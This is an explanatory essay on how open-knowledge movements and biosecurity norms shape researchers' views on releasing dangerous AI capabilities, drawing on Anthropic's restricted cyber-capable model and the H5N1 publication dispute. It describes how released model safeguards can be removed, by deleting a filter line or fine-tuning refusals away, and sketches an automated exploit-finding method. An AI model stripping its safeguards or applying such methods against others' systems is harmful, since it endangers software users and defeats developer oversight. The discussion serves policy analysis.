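# How open-knowledge movements shape researchers' views on releasing dangerous AI capabilities

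## What is being released and what makes it dangerous

AI researchers disagree about what to publish when a model or finding could help an attacker, and they draw on two older schools of thought. The idea that knowledge does most good when it circulates comes from free software, open access to scholarship, open science, hacker culture and the cypherpunks (programmers who spread encryption as a defence against surveillance). Biosecurity, the field that guards against the accidental or deliberate spread of dangerous organisms, is the source of the idea that some findings should reach only a few people.

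In April 2026 the American company Anthropic had to decide who should get its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find security flaws in software and write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known mainly for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of other open-source projects could apply for access. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, and said it would need better safeguards before releasing similar models widely.

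Companies that sell models benefit from describing them as formidable, so outside evidence counts for more. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The figures on what defenders gained come from Anthropic itself. Its *Glasswing initial update* reports that a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model itself rated 6,202 as high or critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison accepted being left out because the risks looked credible to him and he considered extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

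The arrangement changed in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, and a less restricted one, Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported a similar choice at OpenAI in September, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported one at Google in October. Biology poses the same problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, noted that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

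### Weights, services and open source

A laboratory that releases a model is mainly releasing a file of numbers, the model's weights. Training gradually adjusts these numbers, which then determine how the model turns an input into an output. A user also needs inference code, the program that runs the weights, but Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that outsiders can easily write it themselves. The weights are the expensive part, because leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Yet in 2023 the file usually took up less than 256 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

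A developer can keep the file and let people use the model through a service, or publish the file. Intermediate arrangements exist, and they differ in whether outsiders can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. In condensed form, the scale that Bengio and colleagues and Seger and colleagues describe looks like this:

| Kind of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
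|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| Managed access | Use the model through a service, after vetting | Watch use, block requests, update or withdraw the model | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Public service | Use the model through an app or their own programs, sometimes fine-tune it | The same, but with users nobody has vetted | GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and copy the model | Publish a newer version, which nobody has to adopt | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
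| Fully open | All of that, with the training code and data as well | Publish a newer version, which nobody has to adopt | GPT-J |

Companies often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative has maintained a definition of open source since 1998. It sets ten criteria for software licences, including free access to source code, permission to make derived works, and no discrimination against any group of users or field of use. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but the model did not meet these criteria. Its licence excluded firms with more than 700 million monthly users and barred anyone from training other language models on its outputs. The Initiative criticised Meta for using the term.

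Licence terms hardly matter to someone worried about misuse. Seger and colleagues set them aside because a person planning an attack will not respect a licence and nobody can police copies on private machines. But licences matter a good deal in tracing where researchers' values come from. A clause that forbids weapons work discriminates against a field of use, so a model that carries one is not open source by the 1998 criteria, even if the clause is sensible.

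### Why nobody can take weights back

Once a file is public, people copy it. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person will find another copy or will have saved one. Sharing the file only with approved people can also fail. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, and a week later somebody had leaked them online. Managed access through a service prevents that kind of leak because approved users never hold the file, though a thief could still steal it from the company.

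The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A company that runs a model as a service can log requests, close accounts, inspect the examples a customer wants to use for fine-tuning, and give every user a corrected version at once. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine and need not send anything back. That privacy attracts users such as hospitals with patient records, but it is hard to see how a developer could offer it and still monitor how the model is used.

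Users can also remove safeguards from a released model. In the image generator Stable Diffusion, they could remove the safety filter by deleting a single line of inference code. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to undo, but Seger and colleagues thought that someone who had taken one graduate course in machine learning would know enough to do the fine-tuning. Developers have since tried to make open models resist this. OpenAI reported that hostile fine-tuning did not bring its gpt-oss models up to the level it classes as high capability. But Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people disabled safeguards by retraining, and add that the strength of such defences remains difficult to test.

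Releasing weights too early is therefore harder to correct than withholding them too long. Anthropic could restrict its model in April, sell a safeguarded relative in June and sort security professionals into three tiers of access in October. A company that publishes weights in April can't adjust access to them later. That is a reason to wait while evidence is still coming in, though people lose the model's benefits in the meantime. The reason also weakens once equally capable weights are public anyway. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cites a July estimate that put this lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

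### A finding, a method, a model

Researchers publish findings and methods as well as model weights. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's security team handled all three in April. The team withheld most of its findings, described its method and restricted access to the model.

The findings were flaws in specific programs. More than 99 per cent of them still had no patch, so the team gave no details. For some it published cryptographic hashes, short strings that reveal nothing about a document but let readers check later that it existed. Using a finding takes skill, because turning a flaw into an exploit is a separate and often harder job. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview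 did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment, but even it could not build a working exploit from one memory flaw it had found in the software that runs virtual machines. A software flaw also stops being dangerous wherever people install a patch for it. Using the genetic sequence of a pathogen takes a great deal of laboratory work, but there is no patch for it.

The method can be described in a few paragraphs. The team put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, let it experiment, and had another copy judge whether the resulting report was real and interesting. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Anyone can imitate this procedure, but it achieves little with a weak model. Similarly, someone who has a model's training code but not its weights must still supply data and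 computing power, which in 2023 only states, large technology firms and well-funded start-ups could do for a leading model. But training costs fall over time. Seger and colleagues quote estimates that training a model equal to GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

A working model requires the least skill from its user. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to run code on someone else's machine, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit. They were engineers at an AI company, and a beginner might have had more trouble knowing what to ask for or how to use the answer. But the model supplied most of the expertise once needed to turn a flaw into an attack.

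Releasing a model changes how dangerous a finding is. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can also write exploits for publicly known flaws that many users have not yet patched. Where such models are common, anyone with a prompt can exploit a published flaw that once required an expert. A disclosure rule that worked for years may therefore stop working because another organisation published its model's weights.

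### Hazard, capability and marginal risk

People on all sides of this argument use the term "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom noted a general presumption in favour of knowledge and set out only to catalogue the exceptions, not to weigh them against the benefits of information, so the paper cannot settle whether information should be withheld.

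Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to AI. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea. The thought of using fission for a bomb, or a demonstration that a bomb works, may be all that "a suitably prepared developer requires". An attention hazard arises when someone points out the most potent item in a literature that is already public, which saves an adversary from searching for it. Anthropic's announcement avoided most of the data hazard, but every reader could learn from it that a language model can do this work, roughly how, and in what sort of code. Bostrom also observed that concealment is risky, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

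Model weights fit this scheme awkwardly because Bostrom had in mind truths that a person learns and then acts on. Somebody who downloads a model can have it do the work without learning anything. A tradition that defends the free circulation of knowledge plainly covers weights if they are knowledge, but if they are more like equipment, its defenders need a further argument for extending it to them.

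Dual-use research is meant to do good, but others could use its results to do serious harm. Most security research is dual-use. A dangerous capability is a model ability that could substantially help someone carry out a serious attack, chiefly a cyberattack or a biological one (Seger and colleagues also list mass disinformation and self-replication). Developers do not always intend these capabilities. Nobody trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits; it gained that skill as its general coding and reasoning improved. The same improvements made it better at repairing flaws, so a developer cannot easily release a model that can repair flaws but not exploit them.

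Releasing a model with a dangerous capability may not be dangerous if attackers already have something as good. The usual test is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Mythos Preview set off an argument about marginal risk. Researchers at AISLE, a security company, had tested how well other models could reason about exploits, and people cited the results as a sign that cheap open models could already match Mythos Preview. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, objects that describing how a lockpick might work is different from making one and trying it. AISLE had not shown that a cheap model searching a large body of code would find the same flaws. The objection is a good one, and it shows that an estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on which task is used for the comparison.

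Another weakness of marginal risk is that small increases compound, as Bengio and colleagues point out. This makes it a poor guide to policy for a series of releases, even though it is a fair guide to a decision about one model. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10% over the previous level, each looks tolerable compared with its predecessor, but together they multiply the original risk by about 2.6.

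### Descent and resemblance

It is harder to tell whether the open-knowledge movements and biosecurity formed researchers' views on release or only supply arguments for positions they hold for other reasons. Commercial interest is one possible reason. A firm that sells access profits from keeping its model weights private, and Seger and colleagues note that a firm that publishes them can improve its reputation and incorporate outsiders' improvements into its own products.

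Some of the evidence is cited descent, where a researcher names an older movement, its documents or its rules as a source. For example, Carlini and colleagues withhold unpatched flaws "per our coordinated vulnerability disclosure process". Coordinated disclosure is the security profession's practice of telling those who can fix a flaw first and publishing after an agreed delay, which in Anthropic's case is at most 90 plus 45 days. Much of the rest is resemblance, where two arguments are similar but nothing shows that one came from the other. Willison's remark about extra time for trusted teams closely follows the logic of coordinated disclosure, but the remark alone isn't enough to tell whether he had that practice in mind. He might have reached the same idea independently.

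Researchers' own statements that a tradition shaped their views are better evidence, but they can mislead. People may invoke a tradition to win over an audience that admires it, and people who grew up inside one may never think to mention it. Seger and colleagues argue for restricting some models, yet they write that open-sourcing is for many AI researchers "a deeply held professional and personal value", and they connect it to the norms of software communities and academic publishing. They cite no survey for this observation. The strongest evidence would be cases in which researchers follow their tradition against their own interests.

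## What the open-knowledge movements asked for

Whether researchers follow a tradition depends partly on what it requires of them. The founders of the open-knowledge movements all spoke of freedom, but they wanted to free different things. Most wrote about material already published or sold, and their opponents were publishers, software companies and governments. Few considered what a malicious reader might do with the material.

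### Science as common property

The sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought scientists hold one another to in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). One was "communism", his term for the idea that scientific findings belong to the whole community. A discovery builds on other people's work, past and present, so the discoverer can claim recognition for it but not ownership. Merton thought this norm obliged scientists to communicate their findings, and he called secrecy its antithesis.

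Merton inferred the norm from what scientists wrote and what made them indignant. One example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who kept important discoveries to himself. The novelist Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but found such a man "selfish and anti-social", and Merton took those words as a sign that Cavendish had broken a real rule. Cavendish was probably just modest, but on Merton's account scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior motive, so the norm amounts to a duty to publish.

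Merton saw patents and hostile governments as obstacles to sharing knowledge. He quoted an American court's ruling that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public, and noted that some scientists had started taking out patents to keep their work available. Governments worried him more. Issues in Science and Technology's *Merton Redux* connects his ideas to Nazi Germany, where centralised power had made science compete with loyalty to the state. Merton did not discuss findings that might be dangerous to publish. In a footnote added after the war, he observed that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work, but he did not change the norm of sharing.

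Scientists who follow this norm usually help their own careers too, because recognition depends on publication, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the norm influences them. Merton believed that scientists absorb it through example and sanctions until it becomes part of their conscience, but he offered no measurements to support this.

### The hacker ethic and a remark about price

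In November 1984 the journalist Steven Levy published *Hackers*, a history of devoted programmers that begins with the students who worked through the night on MIT's early computers around 1960. Levy summarized their outlook as a "hacker ethic". His list of its principles, reproduced in a review on the technology site Slashdot, includes unlimited access to computers, mistrust of authority and "All information should be free." The reasoning was practical, since people cannot repair a system they are not allowed to inspect, and a programmer who can read the best existing program need not write it again. Bureaucracies restricted this access, and the MIT hackers thought IBM was the worst of them. Levy noted that hackers sometimes applied the principle about information without conditions.

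That same month, Levy discussed the hacker ethic with many of the people he had written about, at a conference near San Francisco. *Keep Designing* (Brand, 1985) printed a transcript. Levy told them that nobody at MIT had ever vowed to follow a hacker ethic, and that he had used the term for a philosophy he felt they shared. Some of them disagreed with parts of it. The programmer Mark Miller resented the suggestion that hackers opposed intellectual property. Robert Woodhead gave his programming tools to anybody who asked but wouldn't let others alter his game *Wizardry*, because he felt his soul was in it. Levy conceded that the early hackers had given up little by sharing. Steve Russell left the code of his 1961 game *Spacewar* in a drawer where anyone could improve it, but he could not have made money from it because only about fifty of the computers it ran on were ever made.

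Participants discussed misuse mainly as theft. Brian Harvey, a former MIT hacker, had felt uncomfortable listening to people who made a living by stealing from the telephone company. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, answered that he had used devices for making free calls only to explore the network, and had paid for his ordinary calls. Richard Stallman, another MIT programmer, said that hackers tend to treat a rule as a challenge when it stops them from doing something innocent in itself. Nobody discussed what hackers should do about activities that are not innocent.

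Stewart Brand, one of the organisers, made the remark that people now shorten to "information wants to be free". He gives his own account in the Long Now Foundation's *The history of “information wants to be free”*. He told the conference that information also wants to be expensive, because the right information in the right place can change a person's life. It wants to be free because the cost of distributing it keeps falling. He was describing two opposing economic pressures, and in later talks he added that technology keeps making the tension between them worse. Both halves of the remark are about price, so even the full version contains no warning about danger.

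When Levy asked him about it for *“Hackers” and “Information Wants to Be Free”* (2014), Brand confirmed that he had been riffing on the line in Levy's book. Levy's line was a moral demand, which Brand turned into an observation about costs, so a duty to release information is based on Levy's line rather than Brand's. Other people nevertheless used Brand's phrase as a demand. The Computer History Museum's *Stewart Brand’s World of Ideas* describes it as an out-of-context rallying cry of the dot-com years, and Levy reports that Chelsea Manning used it in an online chat to explain leaking on a vast scale.

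### Free software and the four freedoms

Stallman recalled in *The GNU Project* that when he joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1971, its software-sharing community was already many years old. By the 1980s companies were selling system software under licences that forbade users to share it. In *The GNU Manifesto* (1985), Stallman asked for volunteers, machines and money to build GNU, a replacement for the Unix operating system that everyone could copy and change. He argued that the golden rule required him to share any program he liked with other people who liked it.

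Stallman resigned from the laboratory so that MIT would have no legal excuse to stop him from giving GNU away. Giving up his job for his principles is better evidence of conviction than a slogan. But he was the movement's founder, and his colleagues behaved differently. By his account, many of the world's best programmers had worked at the laboratory for modest pay, and most left when they could do equally interesting work for a lot of money.

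In the GNU Manifesto, Richard Stallman argued that a company that limits the use of a program reduces the wealth humanity gets from it, and he called this deliberate destruction. He did not discuss what harm a user might do with the program. He also applied a general test that covers far more than software. Because he disliked the consequences of everyone hoarding information, he felt bound to consider it wrong for any one person to do so. But the test depends on which consequences one dislikes, and few people would object if everyone who knew how to make a virus more lethal kept it to themselves.

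The movement later wrote down what it wanted in a definition. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* requires a free program to give its users four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on copies of their own changed versions.

Around 1990 the list had three freedoms. The freedom to run a program was added later and was considered more basic than the others, so it was numbered 0 to put it first without renumbering them.

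Freedom 0 bars people who distribute a program from imposing their own purposes on its users, so a licence that rules out some uses makes the program nonfree. It does not give anyone a right to a program that its author has kept private. Under the definition, people may make changes to a free program and use them at home or at work "without even mentioning that they exist". The GNU Project accepts, but does not insist on, licences that require people to publish the source code of versions they put into public use. A laboratory that never distributes its model therefore does not violate freedom 0. Someone who thinks free software obliges the laboratory to publish has to appeal to Stallman's argument about hoarding instead.

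The definition also bears on safeguards. The GNU Project does not consider it a breach of freedom 0 if a program arbitrarily rejects certain inputs, because users may remove the code responsible. By the same reasoning, a developer could release a model that refuses dangerous requests and still respect the four freedoms, provided the licence let users train the refusals away. Managed access is harder to reconcile with the four freedoms. A developer could give copies to only a few vetted users, but freedom 2 would let each of them pass the model on to anyone.

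### Curiosity and privacy

Stallman wanted to change the terms on which people receive software, but other hackers wanted to get into systems that belonged to someone else. Loyd Blankenship wrote their best-known defence, *The Conscience of a Hacker*, on 8 January 1986, shortly after his arrest, under the name The Mentor (1986). It describes a bright, bored schoolboy who discovers computers and then, over the telephone line, a community of people like himself. He wanted access to networks, and the people in his way were teachers, the police and the "profiteering gluttons" who charged for telephone service.

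Blankenship defended hackers by saying that his only crimes were curiosity, outsmarting adults, and judging people by what they think. He raised the subject of harm to accuse the people who call hackers criminals, saying that they build atomic bombs and wage wars. That gives a reason to doubt the authorities' right to judge, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular break-in hurts anyone. Blankenship also didn't claim that hackers should publish what they find, so a researcher could share all of his distrust of authority and still keep a dangerous finding quiet.

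The cypherpunks had a clearer programme. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), Hughes defined privacy as the power to reveal oneself selectively to the world. He argued that governments and large companies would not grant it out of kindness, so people had to build it themselves with encryption and anonymous payment systems. The cypherpunks would write the software and publish it for anyone in the world to use. Hughes thus wanted the tools for hiding personal information to be public, but not the information itself. When he wrote that information "longs to be free", echoing Brand, he was warning that other people will talk about us unless we protect ourselves.

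Hughes invited questions and concerns from readers but added that the cypherpunks didn't much care whether anyone approved of their software. He also pointed out that nobody can destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system. He thought this protected users from governments that might try to take encryption away, whereas people who worry about open model weights see the same irreversibility as a danger. Irreversibility is an advantage only if the released tool does more good than harm, which Hughes took for granted in the case of encryption.

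### The fight over encryption exports

Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. His *Why I Wrote PGP* gives examples of people who might need it, from someone planning a political campaign to someone writing to a dissident in a repressive country. In June 1991, somebody posted the program to Usenet, a network of discussion groups. American law classed encryption this strong as munitions, and exporting it without a licence was a felony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*. Zimmermann maintained that other people had put PGP on the internet.

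Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. In January 1996 his lawyer, Philip Dubois, told the cypherpunks' mailing list in *News Release* that the prosecutors would not bring charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a printed book, which Zimmermann lists on his website. In 2001 Zimmermann thought the investigation had made PGP more popular and had helped start the controversy that ended the export restrictions.

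Another case tested the restrictions in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in a mathematical paper, in source code and later in plain English instructions for programming it. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it replied that he needed an export licence for all three. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, the rules also required him to register as an arms dealer. After he sued the government, the State Department said that the paper had been exempt, but it still claimed control over the code and the instructions.

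The government argued that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their messages, and that American intelligence agencies would lose information they needed. But it applied this reasoning inconsistently. By 1997 its rules covered encryption code on a floppy disk or a website but generally not the same code printed on paper, although the government reserved the right to restrict printouts that a computer could easily scan.

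In May 1999 two of the three appeal judges sided with Bernstein. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) describes source code as text that programmers write for other people to read and that can express an idea or a method. A computer cannot use it until another program translates it into machine-readable object code. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the decision. The majority held that this licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, and violated the First Amendment.

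The majority objected chiefly to unlimited official discretion and weak procedure. They did not hold that a government can never restrict dangerous code, and they stressed that not all software is expression (Global Freedom of Expression, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, 1999). Judge Bright, who supplied the second vote, also saw merit in the dissenting judge's view that source code often is not expressive, according to the Internet Library. In September the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). A federal court in Ohio had already found encryption code too weakly expressive for full protection, though an appeals court overturned that decision in 2000. "Code is speech" is a reasonable summary of what the activists argued and several judges accepted, but *Bernstein* is a weak precedent for it.

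The reasoning in the encryption cases also fits model weights badly. The judges protected source code because people read it. Hardly anyone can learn a method by reading billions of weights, and a computer can use them without translation, so on this test they look more like object code. A defender of open weights can draw more directly on free software than on those cases. In the manifesto, Stallman argued that restricting programs does more damage than restricting books, partly because people use programs and don't just read and enjoy them. The GNU Project defines source code as the form developers prefer to make changes in, which could include weights, since people who fine-tune a model change them.

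In eWeek's *A New Era for PGP*, Zimmermann admitted that criminals had used his program and said he wished they had not. He called harmful use the central question of the 1990s debate and said he and others had decided, "with our eyes open", that society was better off with encryption. He added that PGP had saved lives around the world. He did not quantify the benefits or the harms, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done so at the time. Weighing benefits against misuse is also the right way to make decisions about AI, but the balance may be different, because encryption mostly helps people protect their privacy, while a model that writes working exploits can help them break into other people's systems.

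### Open source leaves the ethics behind

The free software movement split while Bernstein's case was still in the courts. In January 1998 the browser company Netscape announced that it would publish its source code, and some programmers saw a chance to win over other businesses. They thought that Stallman's moral language put companies off and that the word "free" made people think of price. Stallman had regretted this confusion in a footnote he later added to the manifesto. The programmers adopted the name "open source", and Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative the same year.

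The two camps released much the same software but gave different reasons for doing so. The GNU Project concedes that nearly all open source programs are free by its own definition, and both camps reject licences that exclude particular users or uses. Stallman's side considers every nonfree program unethical, however well it works. The open source side argued that publishing code makes programs better and more reliable, and that it makes good business sense.

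This difference matters when a release might be dangerous. If the results of releasing a particular model look bad, someone who favours openness because it produces better results should change their mind about that model, while someone who regards the user's freedom as a right can accept the same evidence and still refuse to restrict the user. But it is no longer possible to tell which position a person holds from their use of the term "open source".

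### Scholarly literature, published and locked away

Academics had a different complaint, that publishers charged them to read articles other academics had written without payment. In February 2002 sixteen people, most of them from universities, publishing projects and the philanthropist George Soros's Open Society Institute, issued a declaration that came out of a meeting in Budapest. The Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Read the Declaration* calls for free online access to the literature "which scholars give to the world without expectation of payment". This covers peer-reviewed articles and any preprints (drafts that reviewers have not yet checked) that authors wish to post.

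The signatories expected open access to speed up research and to let rich and poor learn from each other. They proposed that scholars deposit copies of their articles in public archives and that new journals cover their costs without charging readers. More than 7,700 people have since signed. Individuals who sign commit to open access for the research they publish, but not to publishing any particular result. A virologist could sign, make all her articles free to read, and leave a dangerous experiment unpublished.

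The declaration lets readers download, copy and search the articles, or use them "for any other lawful purpose". The word "lawful" is its only provision against misuse. Free software's "any purpose" sounds broader, but the practical difference is small because users who break the law are answerable to the state under either text. The GNU Project accepts that developers cannot override export controls and only asks them not to write such controls into their licences.

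The Budapest group did link open access to an older practice, describing it as the meeting of a new technology, the internet, with scholars' tradition of publishing without payment. An essay on the Budapest Open Access Initiative's website calls this tradition "the scientific ethos", which is close to Merton's phrase. Merton described both a duty to publish and the community's right to the findings, but the declaration takes up only the right.

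Aaron Swartz, a young American programmer and activist, thought this was too slow. In the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, Swartz (2008) complained that even if the movement succeeded, it would free only future work and leave the existing scientific record with publishers such as Reed Elsevier. He told students, librarians and scientists that they had a duty to share their access, which most of the world lacked, by passing on passwords and uploading journals to file-sharing networks. He compared this to civil disobedience against unjust laws.

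Some of his wording covers far more than journals. He urged readers to take information "wherever it is stored" and to buy "secret databases" and put them online. Read literally, that would include a database of unpatched software flaws. But his other examples are scientific articles, scanned library books and works already out of copyright, and he objects throughout to companies locking up what he saw as public culture. He opened by saying that information is power but did not consider that giving people some kinds of power is dangerous.

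### What the texts ask of someone with a secret

The texts differ most in what they require of someone who holds unpublished work. A researcher deciding whether to release a dangerous model or finding is usually in that position.

| Text | What should circulate | Who stood in the way | What it asks of someone with unpublished work | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merton, 1942 | Scientific findings | Patent holders, hostile states | Publish it | A later footnote on Hiroshima |
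| Levy's hacker ethic, 1984 | All information | Bureaucracies | Share it | No exception made |
| Stallman, 1985, and the four freedoms | Programs | Software sellers | Share programs, in the manifesto; nothing, in the definition | Counts only restriction as harm |
| The Mentor, 1986 | Access to networks | Schools, police, telephone companies | Nothing | Accuses the state instead |
| Hughes, 1993 | Privacy software | Governments, large companies | Publish it, if it protects privacy | Disapproval will not stop the work |
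| Open Source Initiative, 1998 | Software | Restrictive licences | Nothing | Licences may not exclude a use |
| Budapest Open Access Initiative, 2002 | Journal articles, some preprints | Publishers' prices | Nothing | Lawful purposes only |
| Swartz, 2008 | Scientific and cultural record | Publishers | Copy and share what one can reach | Not discussed |

Merton's norm applies most directly to unpublished findings, and a scientist who withholds one has to justify the exception. But the norm covers scientific knowledge, which a laboratory can publish by describing how a model works and what it can do. It is less clear whether the norm also requires the laboratory to release the model. Merton's scientists shared their results so that colleagues could check and build on them. A model's weights allow checks that a paper does not, so the norm applies to them to some extent, though letting a few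 outside examiners check them might be enough to satisfy it.

The hacker ethic comes closest to a claim on all information, and it is the easiest of these traditions to extend to model weights, hazardous findings or anything else a computer can store. It also has the weakest support for so broad a claim. The principle is one line in a journalist's list, and some of the people the list described disputed it as soon as they saw it. The reason behind the principle, that people need information to fix things, is better than the slogan but applies unevenly. It is a fairly strong reason to tell people about a flaw in software they can repair, but a much weaker reason to publish the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, which nobody can fix.

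## How biologists came to restrict some findings

Biologists' best-known early act of restraint applied to experiments rather than publication. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) because it thought they might be dangerous. In February 1975 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on how to do such work safely. They were worried about what might escape from a laboratory rather than what someone might learn from a journal. Members of a US advisory board cited Asilomar in 2012, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). But they were discussing a pause in announcing results, which Asilomar had not involved.

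Physicists were more used to secrecy than biologists. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, note that an American law of 1946 made all information on nuclear weapons "restricted data" until officials declassified it. Biology had no such blanket rule. The National Academies describe a strong culture of openness among scientists, with risky research restricted through security classification or controls on particular microbes and toxins. A biologist might need permission to keep a dangerous microbe but not to publish findings about it.

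### Self-regulation after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to several public figures in the United States, killing five people and infecting more than a dozen others. Morse (2025), in *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, recalls two journal papers that caused particular alarm after the attacks. In one, researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for wild mice had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even immunised animals, and people feared that someone could do the same with smallpox. In the other, a team had synthesised infectious poliovirus.

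Scientists also worried that the government might impose its own restrictions. Ronald Atlas, then president-elect of the American Society for Microbiology, remembered a sense that unless scientists acted, "government would overreach and there would be censorship", according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. His society and others pushed for researchers to regulate themselves. Review was therefore partly a way to protect openness, and people could support it without believing that many findings were dangerous.

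In 2003 a group of journal editors issued a joint statement on publishing potentially dangerous research. According to *Dual dual-use research of concern*, the editors held that papers must contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the results. They also accepted that people might abuse published information, and that editors should consider changing or refusing a paper if its potential harm outweighed its potential benefit to society. Editors can meet both commitments for nearly every paper, but the two conflict when the details needed to reproduce the work are also what make it dangerous.

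The following year a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink published the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more virulent, which biologists came to call the seven deadly sins. The committee also recommended a national advisory board. The government agreed, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity swore in its members in June 2005. The microbiologist Paul Keim, a member who later became acting chair, told Scientific American that "we all kept from giggling" during the ceremony (*Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*).

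*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board could only advise and had no legal authority over what journals published. Its 2007 guidelines relied mainly on researchers to monitor their own and their colleagues' projects, and even these were largely ignored because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures. In 2005 the board reviewed two papers on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed more than 20 million people, and asked only that the authors explain the public health benefits. Keim later wished the board had spent more time on them. Until late 2011, the board had never recommended withholding part of a paper.

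### Two papers on bird flu

The case that tested the board concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Ingham and Hautefeuille (2011), in *Scientists fight back in 'mutant flu' research row*, reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 573 human cases, 336 of them fatal. The virus rarely passed between people. In 2006 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) called for research on whether it could evolve to do so, and the NIH then funded several projects, including one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that it had paid close attention to laboratory safety but that the possibility of misuse "didn't really surface".

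Both teams made viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*.

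On 12 October couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight board members, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined the review, and members spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials should see. The government made the recommendation public on 20 December, and the board members called it "unprecedented" in the life sciences.

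A month later, on 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that they would stop work on making H5N1 more transmissible for 60 days. The Scientist's *Experts Debate H5N1 Research* counted 39 signatories. They gave up time on their own projects, which suggests they took the public's concern seriously, though they also had an interest in preventing stricter rules. In the summer the US government proposed extending the pause indefinitely, but it lasted about a year. Meanwhile, the journals held the papers back.

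### The case for publishing and the case for redacting

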